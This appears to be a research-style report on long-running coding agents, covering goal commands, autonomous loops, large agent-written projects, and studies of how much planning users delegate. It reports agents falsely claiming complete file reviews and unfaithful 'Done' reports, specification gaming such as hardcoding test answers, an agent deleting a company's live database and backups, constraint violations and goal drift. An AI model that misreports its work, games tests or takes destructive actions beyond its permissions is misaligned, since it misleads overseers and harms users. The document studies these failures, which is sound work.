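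Agents can also share a project without a main agent. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had each of 16 agents claim a task by writing a small text file. If two chose the same task, the version-control system made the second pick another. Every session started without memory of the previous ones, so the agents kept notes on their progress and on failed approaches.

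### What a goal command does

Even with a good plan file, an agent usually stops after a turn and waits for somebody to tell it to continue. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both have a command, /goal, that removes this wait. For the date library, a user might type:

```
/goal No file uses the old date library and all 300 tests pass.
Do not change or delete any test. Stop after 40 turns.
```

The text of the goal is both the starting prompt and the test of completion. Codex and Claude Code otherwise handle goals differently, according to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* and Anthropic's documentation.

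| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the harness stores | The goal, its status, its budget and a record of progress, all tied to one conversation | A condition of up to 4,000 characters, tied to one session |
| What restarts the model | The harness, once the conversation is idle, if no user message is waiting and some budget is left | The harness, after a turn that leaves the condition unmet |
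| Who judges completion | The working model, after comparing the goal with evidence such as test results | A separate, smaller model that reads the conversation |
| How the user intervenes | Pauses, resumes or clears the goal | Clears or replaces the goal, or interrupts the run |
| What else can end or pause the run | The budget runs out, or the agent needs something from the user | The judge decides that the condition is impossible, or an error occurs that the user has to fix |

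In Claude Code, the judge gives a short reason with each verdict, which the working model uses as guidance for the next turn. The judge can't run commands or open files, so if the agent reports that all tests pass, the judge has to look for the test results in the conversation. It could miss that the agent edited another file after running the tests.

Codex can run the tests again before it marks the goal complete, but then the model that did the work also judges it. OpenAI instructs the model to audit the work against real evidence, and not to finish just because it believes the work is probably done. The model may not follow this instruction, just as it may not follow an approval boundary that exists only in a prompt. When a program can test the condition, a script is safer than either kind of judge. Claude Code can run one after every turn through a Stop hook.

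Both products try to stop an agent that keeps running without doing anything. Codex skips the next automatic restart if the model used no tools after the last one. Claude Code returns control to the user after several turns without a tool call. Neither command is meant to give the agent new permissions. In its manual mode, Claude Code still asks before any action that the user's settings don't already allow.

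### Writing loops instead of prompts

Some developers now write programs that also set the goals. Such a program might look for new faults every morning, give each one to an agent, have a second agent review the repair, and record the result. *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) quotes the developer Peter Steinberger as saying that people should be "designing loops that prompt your agents". Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, has similarly said that his "job is to write loops".

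Osmani says a loop needs scheduled runs, a separate copy of the code for each agent, written project knowledge, connections to other tools, subagents that check the work, and a memory outside the conversation. A year earlier, developers had to build most of this themselves, but Codex and Claude Code now include all of it. Osmani thinks loops may be the future of working with coding agents, but he is still sceptical and warns about the cost.

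A loop can be very simple. Carlini's was designed to run indefinitely, restarting Claude with the same instructions whenever it finished, though it once ended because Claude accidentally shut down the program running it. Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests, because an agent with a faulty test will work hard on the wrong problem.

Kenny (2026) argues in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver* that running an agent in a loop until the tests pass works only when the tests describe the whole job. On a new product, nobody knows all the ways it can fail. A screen may look finished while storing nothing, and more turns just produce more work that only looks finished. Kenny has the loop send a real user's request through the product, find the largest gap in the result, close it, and add a test so that it stays closed. The agent may change the product but not the requests or the scoring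 rules, because it could otherwise raise its score by making the test easier.

Kenny's objection applies less to the date library, where the old program already shows what the new one should do. It applies strongly to a goal such as making the booking page easier to use. The agent can't tell by itself whether it has succeeded, and a loop would let it go wrong for longer before anyone looked.

### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

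The best-documented long project of 2026, rewriting Bun in Rust, resembles the date example on a much larger scale. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves, and memory mistakes had caused many of Bun's faults. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes, but Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig.

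In May 2026, agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 rewrote Bun in Rust in 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the code, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. Agents then documented how long the program needed each piece of data. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

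The run went wrong within about two minutes because the agents shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that hid or erased the others' unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude forbid those commands in its instructions to the agents, then divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each and 64 in total.

For each file, one agent wrote the translation and at least two others looked for errors. The reviewers had separate context windows, saw only the change and not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer found code that compiled but freed the same memory twice. Other loops fixed compiler errors, got individual commands working, and worked through the failing tests. There were about 50 of these workflows, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring them. When an error kept coming back, Sumner had Claude change the loop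 that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

Anthropic puts the cost at around $165,000 at its public prices, or about 31 cents per line of the original code. The Rust version passed all of Bun's existing tests before the team adopted it. Users and developers later found 19 new faults, which the team has fixed. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that "barely anyone noticed" the change.

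Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so these are the developer's own accounts of a success. The conditions were also unusually good. The old code specified almost everything the new code had to do. The tests, which contained a million checks, were written in a third language, so they could run against both versions. Different agents could work on most of the files at the same time.

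Carlini's compiler had fewer of these advantages. Its 16 agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, started with no code, worked for two weeks, and cost just under $20,000. They made steady progress while they had hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they all ran into the same fault and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel, so each agent could work on different files. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and there was one component that the agents couldn't make small enough for Linux to accept.

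The table compares these projects with a web browser that the software company Cursor had agents build. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports the scale of Cursor's work, and Fortune (2026) describes the browser as buggy and incomplete.

| Project | Time | Agents at once | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi's design tool | 25 hours | 1 | 13 million | Works, but not ready for customers |
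| Carlini's compiler | 2 weeks | 16 | 2.1 billion | Compiles Linux with some outside help, produces slow code |
| Sumner's Bun rewrite | 11 days | 64 | 79 billion, mostly reread text | In everyday use |
| Cursor's browser | weeks | hundreds | trillions | Buggy and incomplete |

Using more agents and tokens didn't produce a more finished product. The Bun agents had a complete original and a thorough set of tests, which probably mattered more than how many agents there were. They also used a newer model than the other projects, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each advantage contributed.

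### Stopping too soon and reporting success

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long jobs, such as repairing a robot's mapping software or reproducing a figure from a research paper. Runs could last up to 90 minutes and used an average of 9.8 million tokens. The grader gave partial credit, so an agent that almost finished scored higher than one that achieved nothing.

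Only 50 of the 782 runs earned at least 95% of the marks, and another 90 earned between 75% and 95%. The best model, Grok 4.5, reached the 95% level on 28.3% of the jobs. Li and colleagues found that some agents ran out of time, while others stopped too early or failed to check their work properly. The visible checks covered only file formats and a few simple examples. Most of the marks came from harder, hidden cases, so an agent that stopped once the visible checks passed would do badly.

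The time limit accounts for some of the low scores. MiniMax M3 used the full 90 minutes on average, so it might have finished more jobs with more time. The tests also predate the GPT-6 models and included no Claude model, so they don't show how far the best current agents get.

An agent that stops early does more harm if it also reports that it has finished. To measure this, Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to find security faults in a billing program. All the files fitted into each model's context window, and the agents were free to open them. The researchers counted a file as read if the model received even one line unique to it. They also asked the agents to report how much they had covered.

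In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed in its report to have done a full review or didn't mention the files it had missed. The four models below had 100 runs each.

| Model | Read some of every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention a gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
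| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file, which suggests that they skipped files that mattered. Requiring agents to use subagents led to more complete reviews, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

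These false claims contradict the agent's record of the files it opened. A separate judge that reads the whole conversation, like the one in Claude Code, could in principle catch them. The experiment used ordinary prompts without a goal command, so it doesn't show how often a judge would catch them.

Other false reports are harder to catch because the agent did everything it described. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the request it was meant to update was unchanged. Of the false claims the study examined, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, most often by calling it complete when part of what the user asked for was missing.

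### Ability that a model doesn't use

Opening a file is easy for these models, so the unread files raise the question of how fully an agent applies its ability to a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to measure this:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

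A score of 1 means that the model used all of its ability, so even a weak model can score 1. A score of 0 means that it did no better than acting at random.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were imprecise. The researchers tested each model's measuring skill in a separate task. Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, and a model making full use of its measuring skill would average 17 cm. If its towers actually average 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

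Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. A single measurement of a 10 cm block was typically off by about 1 cm. Averaging nine would have cut that error to about a third, since random error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements.

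Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability, but most models fell short on at least some tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to be brief or to finish quickly, which would conflict with the goal in the prompt.

They left reasoning models out because these often made up the results of their own actions, which made them hard to test. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current agents. The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues are the closest thing to an update. They show leading agents of 2026 leaving easy and relevant work undone, though they don't calculate a score from 0 to 1. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues for examining a model's internal activity as well. As models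 become more capable, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of their goals, because behaving well may also be useful to a model with a different goal.

### Drifting away from the goal

An agent can also work hard on something other than its goal. After moving the booking program to the new library, it might tidy up how dates appear on the screen, then rearrange the booking form, then rewrite the code behind it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this goal drift and says it is hard to detect because each action looks reasonable at the time. A final check may find the drift only after the agent has wasted hours. The paper proposes training a second agent to watch the work and step in.

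Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift with a simulated investment fund. The model's instructions set one goal, such as making the most profit. Staff and investors sent messages pressing it to cut carbon emissions instead, though none told it to change its goal. The drift score was the fall in the share of money invested in companies that fit the goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2.

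With a plainly stated profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93, which is severe drift. Every model drifted less when they were also told that profit was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore emissions. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and the more explicit instructions. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, which they included for comparison, the models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, although their instructions still stated the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 stayed reliably on course in every version of the test. Models that wrote out their reasoning mostly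 resisted drift better, but some identified the right goal and still failed to act on it fully.

In one version, the goal changed partway through from cutting emissions to making a profit. Most models put new money into profitable companies but kept old investments they should have sold. An agent moving to a new date library could make the same kind of mistake by using the new library in new code but never replacing the old one in existing code.

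These results resemble the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in long sums, where models made more errors when the record was already full of them. The results matter for any agent that continues from another agent's conversation or summary. A plan file that restates the original goal might help, but Menon and colleagues didn't test one.

Drift also depends on the values a model has learned. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely to break instructions that conflicted with security or privacy than instructions that supported them. Comments in the code that appealed to those values could trigger violations, which tended to increase as a run went on. An agent that ignores an instruction to weaken security may be protecting its user, but an attacker could write such comments to make it ignore a legitimate instruction.

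### What a long run costs

Because the model reads the conversation again at every step, the cost of a run grows faster than its length. If each of n steps adds k tokens, the total input is

k + 2k + 3k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) / 2.

If each step adds 1,000 tokens, 200 steps take about 20 million input tokens and 400 steps take about 80 million, so doubling the steps quadruples the cost unless compaction shortens the conversation. Providers reduce the price by caching, which means saving their calculations for text the model has already processed. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input. In the Bun rewrite, 72 billion of the 78 billion input tokens came from the cache.

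Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was the most expensive model at about $26 per job, but it completed only one of the 46 jobs. Grok 4.5 completed 13 at about $11 per job.

Some of the worst waste comes from waiting. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* analyses the software company's own archive of 3,808 Codex sessions from July to September 2026. Only 52 sessions used goal mode, but they accounted for half of the 59.2 billion input tokens, averaging about 570 million tokens each, compared with 8 million for the others. People tend to set goals for longer jobs, so goal mode isn't responsible for the whole difference. The company hasn't published the logs, so nobody else can check the analysis.

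In one recorded session, an agent wasted tokens while waiting for its subagents to finish. Goal mode restarted it 0.03 seconds after each turn, and each time it checked on them and reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens. This happened 173 times in 48 minutes. Codex's rule against restarting an idle agent didn't help, because each check used a tool and so counted as activity. Most models also lacked a tool for pausing, which Codex provided by default only to GPT-6 Astra.

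Claude Code avoids much of this by not judging the goal while a subagent or another background task is running. It wakes the agent when the task finishes, and otherwise has it check for problems after 30 minutes and less often after that. Relux Works recommends a similar approach for Codex, which is to turn on the pause tool, wait for all the subagents with a single call, and give every goal a budget. It estimates that an hour of waiting could use about half a million tokens, compared with between 83 million and 188 million in its archive.

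## How much planning users hand over in practice

People used goal mode in only about 1.4% of the Codex sessions in Relux Works' archive. That figure comes from one company and doesn't count sessions where users described the result they wanted without using the special command. In larger records of coding sessions, the model usually chooses the individual steps, but users still choose much of the approach. In one large collection, users interrupted or corrected the agent on about half of their turns.

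### Whole tasks in chat

Anthropic has tracked delegation since early 2025 in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. A model sorts a sample of conversations into five types. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a complete task, such as translating a document. In a feedback loop, the user also sends short follow-ups, such as asking for a more casual version of an email. Anthropic counts these two types as automation and the other three as augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on the task together.

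The directive share rose from 27% in the first edition to 39% in the September 2025 edition, which suggested a rapid move towards delegation. Automation then stopped rising and fell from about half of Claude.ai conversations in the September edition, as Anthropic reported, to 45% in a November 2025 sample, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Augmentation was 52% in that sample and 53% in February 2026, PPC Land reports.

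Averages like these can move even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose developers delegate 60% of their conversations and casual users 30%. If casual users go from a fifth of all conversations to three-fifths, the average falls from 54% to 42%. Anthropic notes in its March 2026 edition that more casual users began signing up around February. These new users could have hidden a rise in delegation among existing users that month, but they arrived too late to explain the earlier fall.

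A conversation can also be directive without containing a goal-directed prompt. The manager's five-step prompt about late trucks would count as directive because it hands over the whole job at once, even though it prescribes every step. The same problem affects figures for the API, the service through which companies' own programs send prompts to Claude. Anthropic classified 77% of business use there as automation in September 2025, but those programs may send the same detailed procedure thousands of times.

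Since January 2026, Anthropic has also estimated how much autonomy users give Claude, which is a closer measure of how much planning they hand over. In the latest edition, from June 2026, translations and calculations score lowest on a five-point scale, while apps, games and presentations score highest. A user can therefore delegate a translation completely and still leave the model almost nothing to decide.

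### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each one as the user's or Claude's. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

Anthropic uses "planning" more broadly than planning researchers do, to include decisions about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. In the date library example, replacing the library and requiring all 300 tests to pass would both be planning decisions, though they state the result without choosing any steps. Decisions such as which files to change and which commands to run count as execution, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. So the 70% figure doesn't mean that users work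 out most of the steps. It includes choosing an approach, which is real planning, but doesn't separate that from setting the goal.

Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The average fell to about eight when users made most of the execution decisions and rose to about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. Sessions by experts in the subject averaged 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices.

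Much of that gap comes from differences in the work. After adjusting for the kind and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up its five-level scale of expertise. Over four steps, that compounds to about 41%, whereas the unadjusted gap is 140%.

### Automatic approval and interruptions

An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed in several months, but the longest turns got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

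New users let Claude Code run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

Auto-approval and interruptions can rise together because approving and interrupting are alternative ways to supervise. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad command before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt, while users who have turned approval off have to watch the agent and stop it when it goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have changed how they do it.

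More interruptions per turn needn't mean closer supervision, because longer turns also leave more room for an interruption. If new users' turns contained five actions and experienced users' turns contained 12, like those of Anthropic's novices and experts, new users would interrupt 1% of actions and experienced users 0.75%. This is only an illustration, because someone can know a subject well without having used Claude Code for long.

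Manual approval also doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the request. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to do this more, and they used no more safeguards than others. That makes Anthropic's conclusion look somewhat optimistic, because an interruption shows that a user was watching at that moment, but nobody knows how many bad actions went unnoticed.

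*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent check on Anthropic's measurements, based on almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who chose to make their logs public. The table compares its results for Claude Code with Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | about 45 seconds | about 20 seconds |
| Length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 | over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
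| Turns that users interrupt | 5% (new users) to 9% (experienced users) | 3.5–5.2%, depending on who writes the code |
| Claude's requests for clarification | more frequent than interruptions | about 3% of turns |

In both sources, most turns are short and a few are very long. The sources differ on whether Claude or the user is more likely to stop the work, perhaps because their users differ. The developers Baumann and colleagues studied are early adopters working on public code.

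Most corrections come after a turn has ended. Users rejected the result, reported a failure or asked for a correction after about 46% of prompts. Adding interruptions brings the total to 50%. Most of these users kept the same goal. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", the researchers' term for someone who corrects details without changing the goal.

In under 20% of sessions in February 2026, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users kept. That share rose to over 50% in recent months. Users objected about as often in those sessions as in others, so they still had firm views on how the agent should write code even when they wrote almost none of it themselves.

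### Developers who plan first

Experienced developers often work out the steps before they let an agent start. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 of them at work between August and October 2025 and surveyed 99 more. Two of the 13 made plans of about 70 steps with an agent's help, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time. The typical developer had the agent do about two steps per prompt. One wrote a numbered procedure for a new feature and told the agent to do only the first step.

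In the survey, 28 developers said agents were suitable for following a well-defined plan, and two disagreed. For high-level planning, such as designing a whole project, 13 found them suitable and 23 didn't. These results are more than a year old, and the 13 developers whom a researcher observed knew they were being watched, which may have made them more careful.

In Wu and colleagues' survey a year later, planning was still the activity developers were least willing to hand over. Only 34% gave agents high autonomy in planning, compared with 53% in testing, but 13% let the agent plan independently. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. This suggests that developers work in very different ways that an average doesn't show, though the survey isn't representative because the researchers recruited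 mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site.

Many developers now share the planning with the agent. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers put most of their supervision into the plan so that they would have less to do later. They had agents help write it, which exposed missing details, and some compared plans from several agents. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Kiro have shared planning built in. According to *Waypoint* (2026), they produce a specification, a technical plan and a list of tasks, and the user reviews each document before the tool generates the next. The user can reject the model's proposed steps before any are carried out.

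A short prompt can also invoke a long procedure. Codex and Claude Code let users save instructions for a recurring job as a "skill", and the agent used one in 28% of the Claude Code sessions in Baumann and colleagues' collection. The prompt "prepare the monthly delay report" states only a result, but a saved skill may list every step.

### Bigger requests and people who don't program

OpenAI's data show that Codex users have begun to ask for much larger pieces of work. For *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests estimated to take at least eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

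These are shares of users who did something at least once in a month, so heavier use alone would raise them. If one request in 100 is that large, a user who sends ten has about a 10% chance of including one, and a user who sends 100 has a 63% chance. But if requests hadn't become larger, a rise from 2.1% to 25.6% would take a very large increase in use. The figures also come from the small group of sampled users who let OpenAI train on their data.

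Users tend to make their biggest request first. In Codex conversations, they were more than twice as likely to ask for over an hour's work in their opening message as in their fourth. Johnston and colleagues think people start with the broadest part of a job and then refine it, which fits the frequent corrections in open-source projects.

OpenAI says knowledge workers who aren't developers make up about 20% of Codex users, and that their number is growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. They mostly ask for reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. Among Claude Code sessions that produced code, 29% of those run by people outside software occupations had a result supported by tests, saved work or the user's own confirmation, compared with 34% for software workers.

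Knowledge of the task matters more than the ability to program. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These figures describe what people ask for and how often it works. There is much less evidence on whether non-programmers prescribe steps, and a detailed study like the one of the 13 developers would help answer that.

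The heaviest delegation happens inside the AI companies. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents working at once, while about two-thirds of outside users never had more than one. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents in interactive sessions there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. These pressures give employees a reason to hand over decisions they would otherwise have kept.

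### Abler models, different products or different users

Some evidence suggests that users are delegating more because models have improved. One developer surveyed by Huang and colleagues said that a few months earlier, tasks had to be quite small for an agent to do them well. Among Anthropic employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

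The longest turns in Claude Code grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause. The evidence is fairly weak, because people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do and to trust it.

There is stronger evidence that product design affects how much users delegate. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Claude had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About a third of this gap came from users producing different things, and two-thirds from their delegating more when they produced the same things. For a blog post, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single prompt. Claude Code users choose stronger models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points in sessions that used Sonnet,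 Anthropic's mid-range model.

That comparison makes it unlikely that the model accounts for the whole gap, but it can't separate the effect of the product from differences between the people who choose it. A writer who wants to discuss every paragraph will probably open a chat, and one who just wants a finished draft may prefer Claude Code. The same problem arises with Codex. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees use it, compared with 17.3% of users at other organisations and fewer than 1% of individuals. Johnston and colleagues argue that ability alone can't explain such differences, since the same models are available to everyone. OpenAI's employees also have unlimited use, training and colleagues who know the product well.

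Changes in who uses agents, and for what, can raise or lower the averages. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. An increase in actions per prompt over those months could therefore come from the change in tasks. The rise in automatic approval with experience may also partly reflect which users keep using Claude Code. People who dislike letting an agent run freely may quit long before their 750th session, which would raise the average among those who remain.

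From the published data, researchers can separate the effect of different outputs from that of different habits, and can see that people use the same model very differently, but they can't separate the effect of better models from that of trust growing over time, or the effect of a product's design from that of its users' preferences. A company could separate the first pair by giving a random half of its new users an older model, and the second by turning on automatic approval for a random half. But in the studies from Anthropic and OpenAI, people chose their own tools and settings.

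## What goes wrong when only the result is specified

When a user specifies only the result and not the steps, the model chooses which files to open, what to change and when to stop. The user often doesn't realise that there are choices to make, and the model may choose differently from how the user would have.

A plan can reach the stated goal and still leave things in a state the user dislikes. A PDDL task restricts which actions a plan can use, but an agent with a command line can do almost anything the computer allows.

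Better planning can make this worse. Suppose an agent picks the shortest plan it can find that meets the goal. If the only one it finds is an honest repair in 40 steps, it does the repair. A better planner also finds a three-step shortcut that meets only the wording of the goal, and picks that. But the better planner will also find honest solutions that the weaker one misses, so more ability doesn't always lead to more bad plans. The risk is greatest when no honest plan exists, because the agent then has to choose between a bad plan and giving up.

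### Two ways to make all the tests pass

Suppose the delivery company's booking program adds days to a date but never moves to the next month. If a package leaves on 30 January and takes four days, the program gives its arrival date as 34 January. One test checks this booking and fails, so the company tells an agent to make all tests pass.

| Version of the program | Tested booking: 30 January plus 4 days | New booking: 29 March plus 4 days |
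|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 34 January | 33 March |
| Intended repair: carry extra days into the next month | 3 February | 2 April |
| Unintended repair: answer "3 February" for this one booking | 3 February | 33 March |

Both repairs make the test pass, and editing the test to expect 34 January would too. A better instruction would be to correct how the program adds days to dates, without changing the tests or writing code that applies only to them. A few more tests the agent hasn't seen would expose the unintended repair.

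Reinforcement learning can teach a model to take such shortcuts. Either repair gets the same reward if it passes the tests, so training strengthens whichever one the model happens to find.

The unintended repair is an example of specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal or test in a way its author did not want. Two other failures have different causes. The user may leave out something the agent needs to know, such as which bookings to correct, and the agent may guess. The agent may also break a rule to get the right result, for example by sending customers' records to an outside service to check the dates.

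### Missing information

In 2026, an agent working for PocketOS deleted the company's live database and backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. The user had reportedly meant the work to stay in a test copy of the system, but the instruction didn't enforce that. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the incident and tests how often agents make this kind of mistake.

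Researchers wrote 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of code, and worded each in 32 ways, keeping the system and the correct action the same. When the instruction named the exact object, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When the instruction was vaguest, using phrases such as "the old one" that fitted several objects, the agent did so in only 8.6% of those runs and changed a wrong object in 75.1%.

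The agents became only slightly more hesitant as the object became vaguer, acting in 70.9% of runs when it was clear and 59.5% when it was vaguest. Wording that placed the job on a shared or live system, where a mistake would do more harm, made almost no difference (64.0%, compared with 65.5%).

The paper's summary reports that agents overstepped in 55.8–67.8% of runs, but this counts only runs in which the agent did something. Across all runs, the range is 27–46%. The tests also left out the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so these rates may be too high for the best current agents.

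In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and varied the goal, the context and the constraints separately, making each either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all.

| What was wrong with the instruction | Finished the task | Kept the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
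| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent without a clear goal usually fails to finish, so the user will notice the problem. If the constraints are unclear instead, the agent breaks them but still finishes about as often as usual, so the user may not notice. The 0% in the last row shows how risky it is to assume that an agent will guess an unstated limit. It isn't evidence of disobedience, because the request no longer stated the rules. The researchers had also supplied tools that could break them.

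### Asking instead of guessing

The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two important details from long tasks, then gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user who knew the missing details. The table shows results for 100 tasks that required several software tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Full instruction | Details missing | Details missing, agent can ask | Runs in which it asked |
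|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The size of the drop partly reflects how the researchers picked the tasks. They kept only tasks that the first three models had already solved, and for half of the 100 tasks they chose deletions that had made agents fail in every trial. The recovery is more informative. When the models could ask questions, most regained more than half of what they had lost, but none regained all of it.

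Models asked questions much less often on programming tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and its success rate did not improve, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models may have been accustomed to finding what they needed in the code.

Questions also take up the user's time. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs. It asked only 124 when they told it that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, but it still made about two-thirds of the extra progress. Telling a model when a question is worth asking can therefore prevent many interruptions with a moderate loss of progress.

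An agent has to notice a gap before it can ask about it. Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led to confident wrong assumptions, while complete omissions were sometimes easier to spot. Huang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since missing goals lowered success more than ambiguous ones, but nobody answered their agents' questions. To estimate the effect of answers, they replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result under full instructions. On that estimate, success with a missing goal rises from 12.5% to 36.6%, above the 31.6% for an ambiguous goal.

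When constraints are missing, the same estimate raises success only from 0% to about 3%. An agent that doesn't know what to produce can tell that something is missing, but nothing in the request shows that a constraint was left out. Users therefore can't rely on the agent to ask about their constraints and have to state them.

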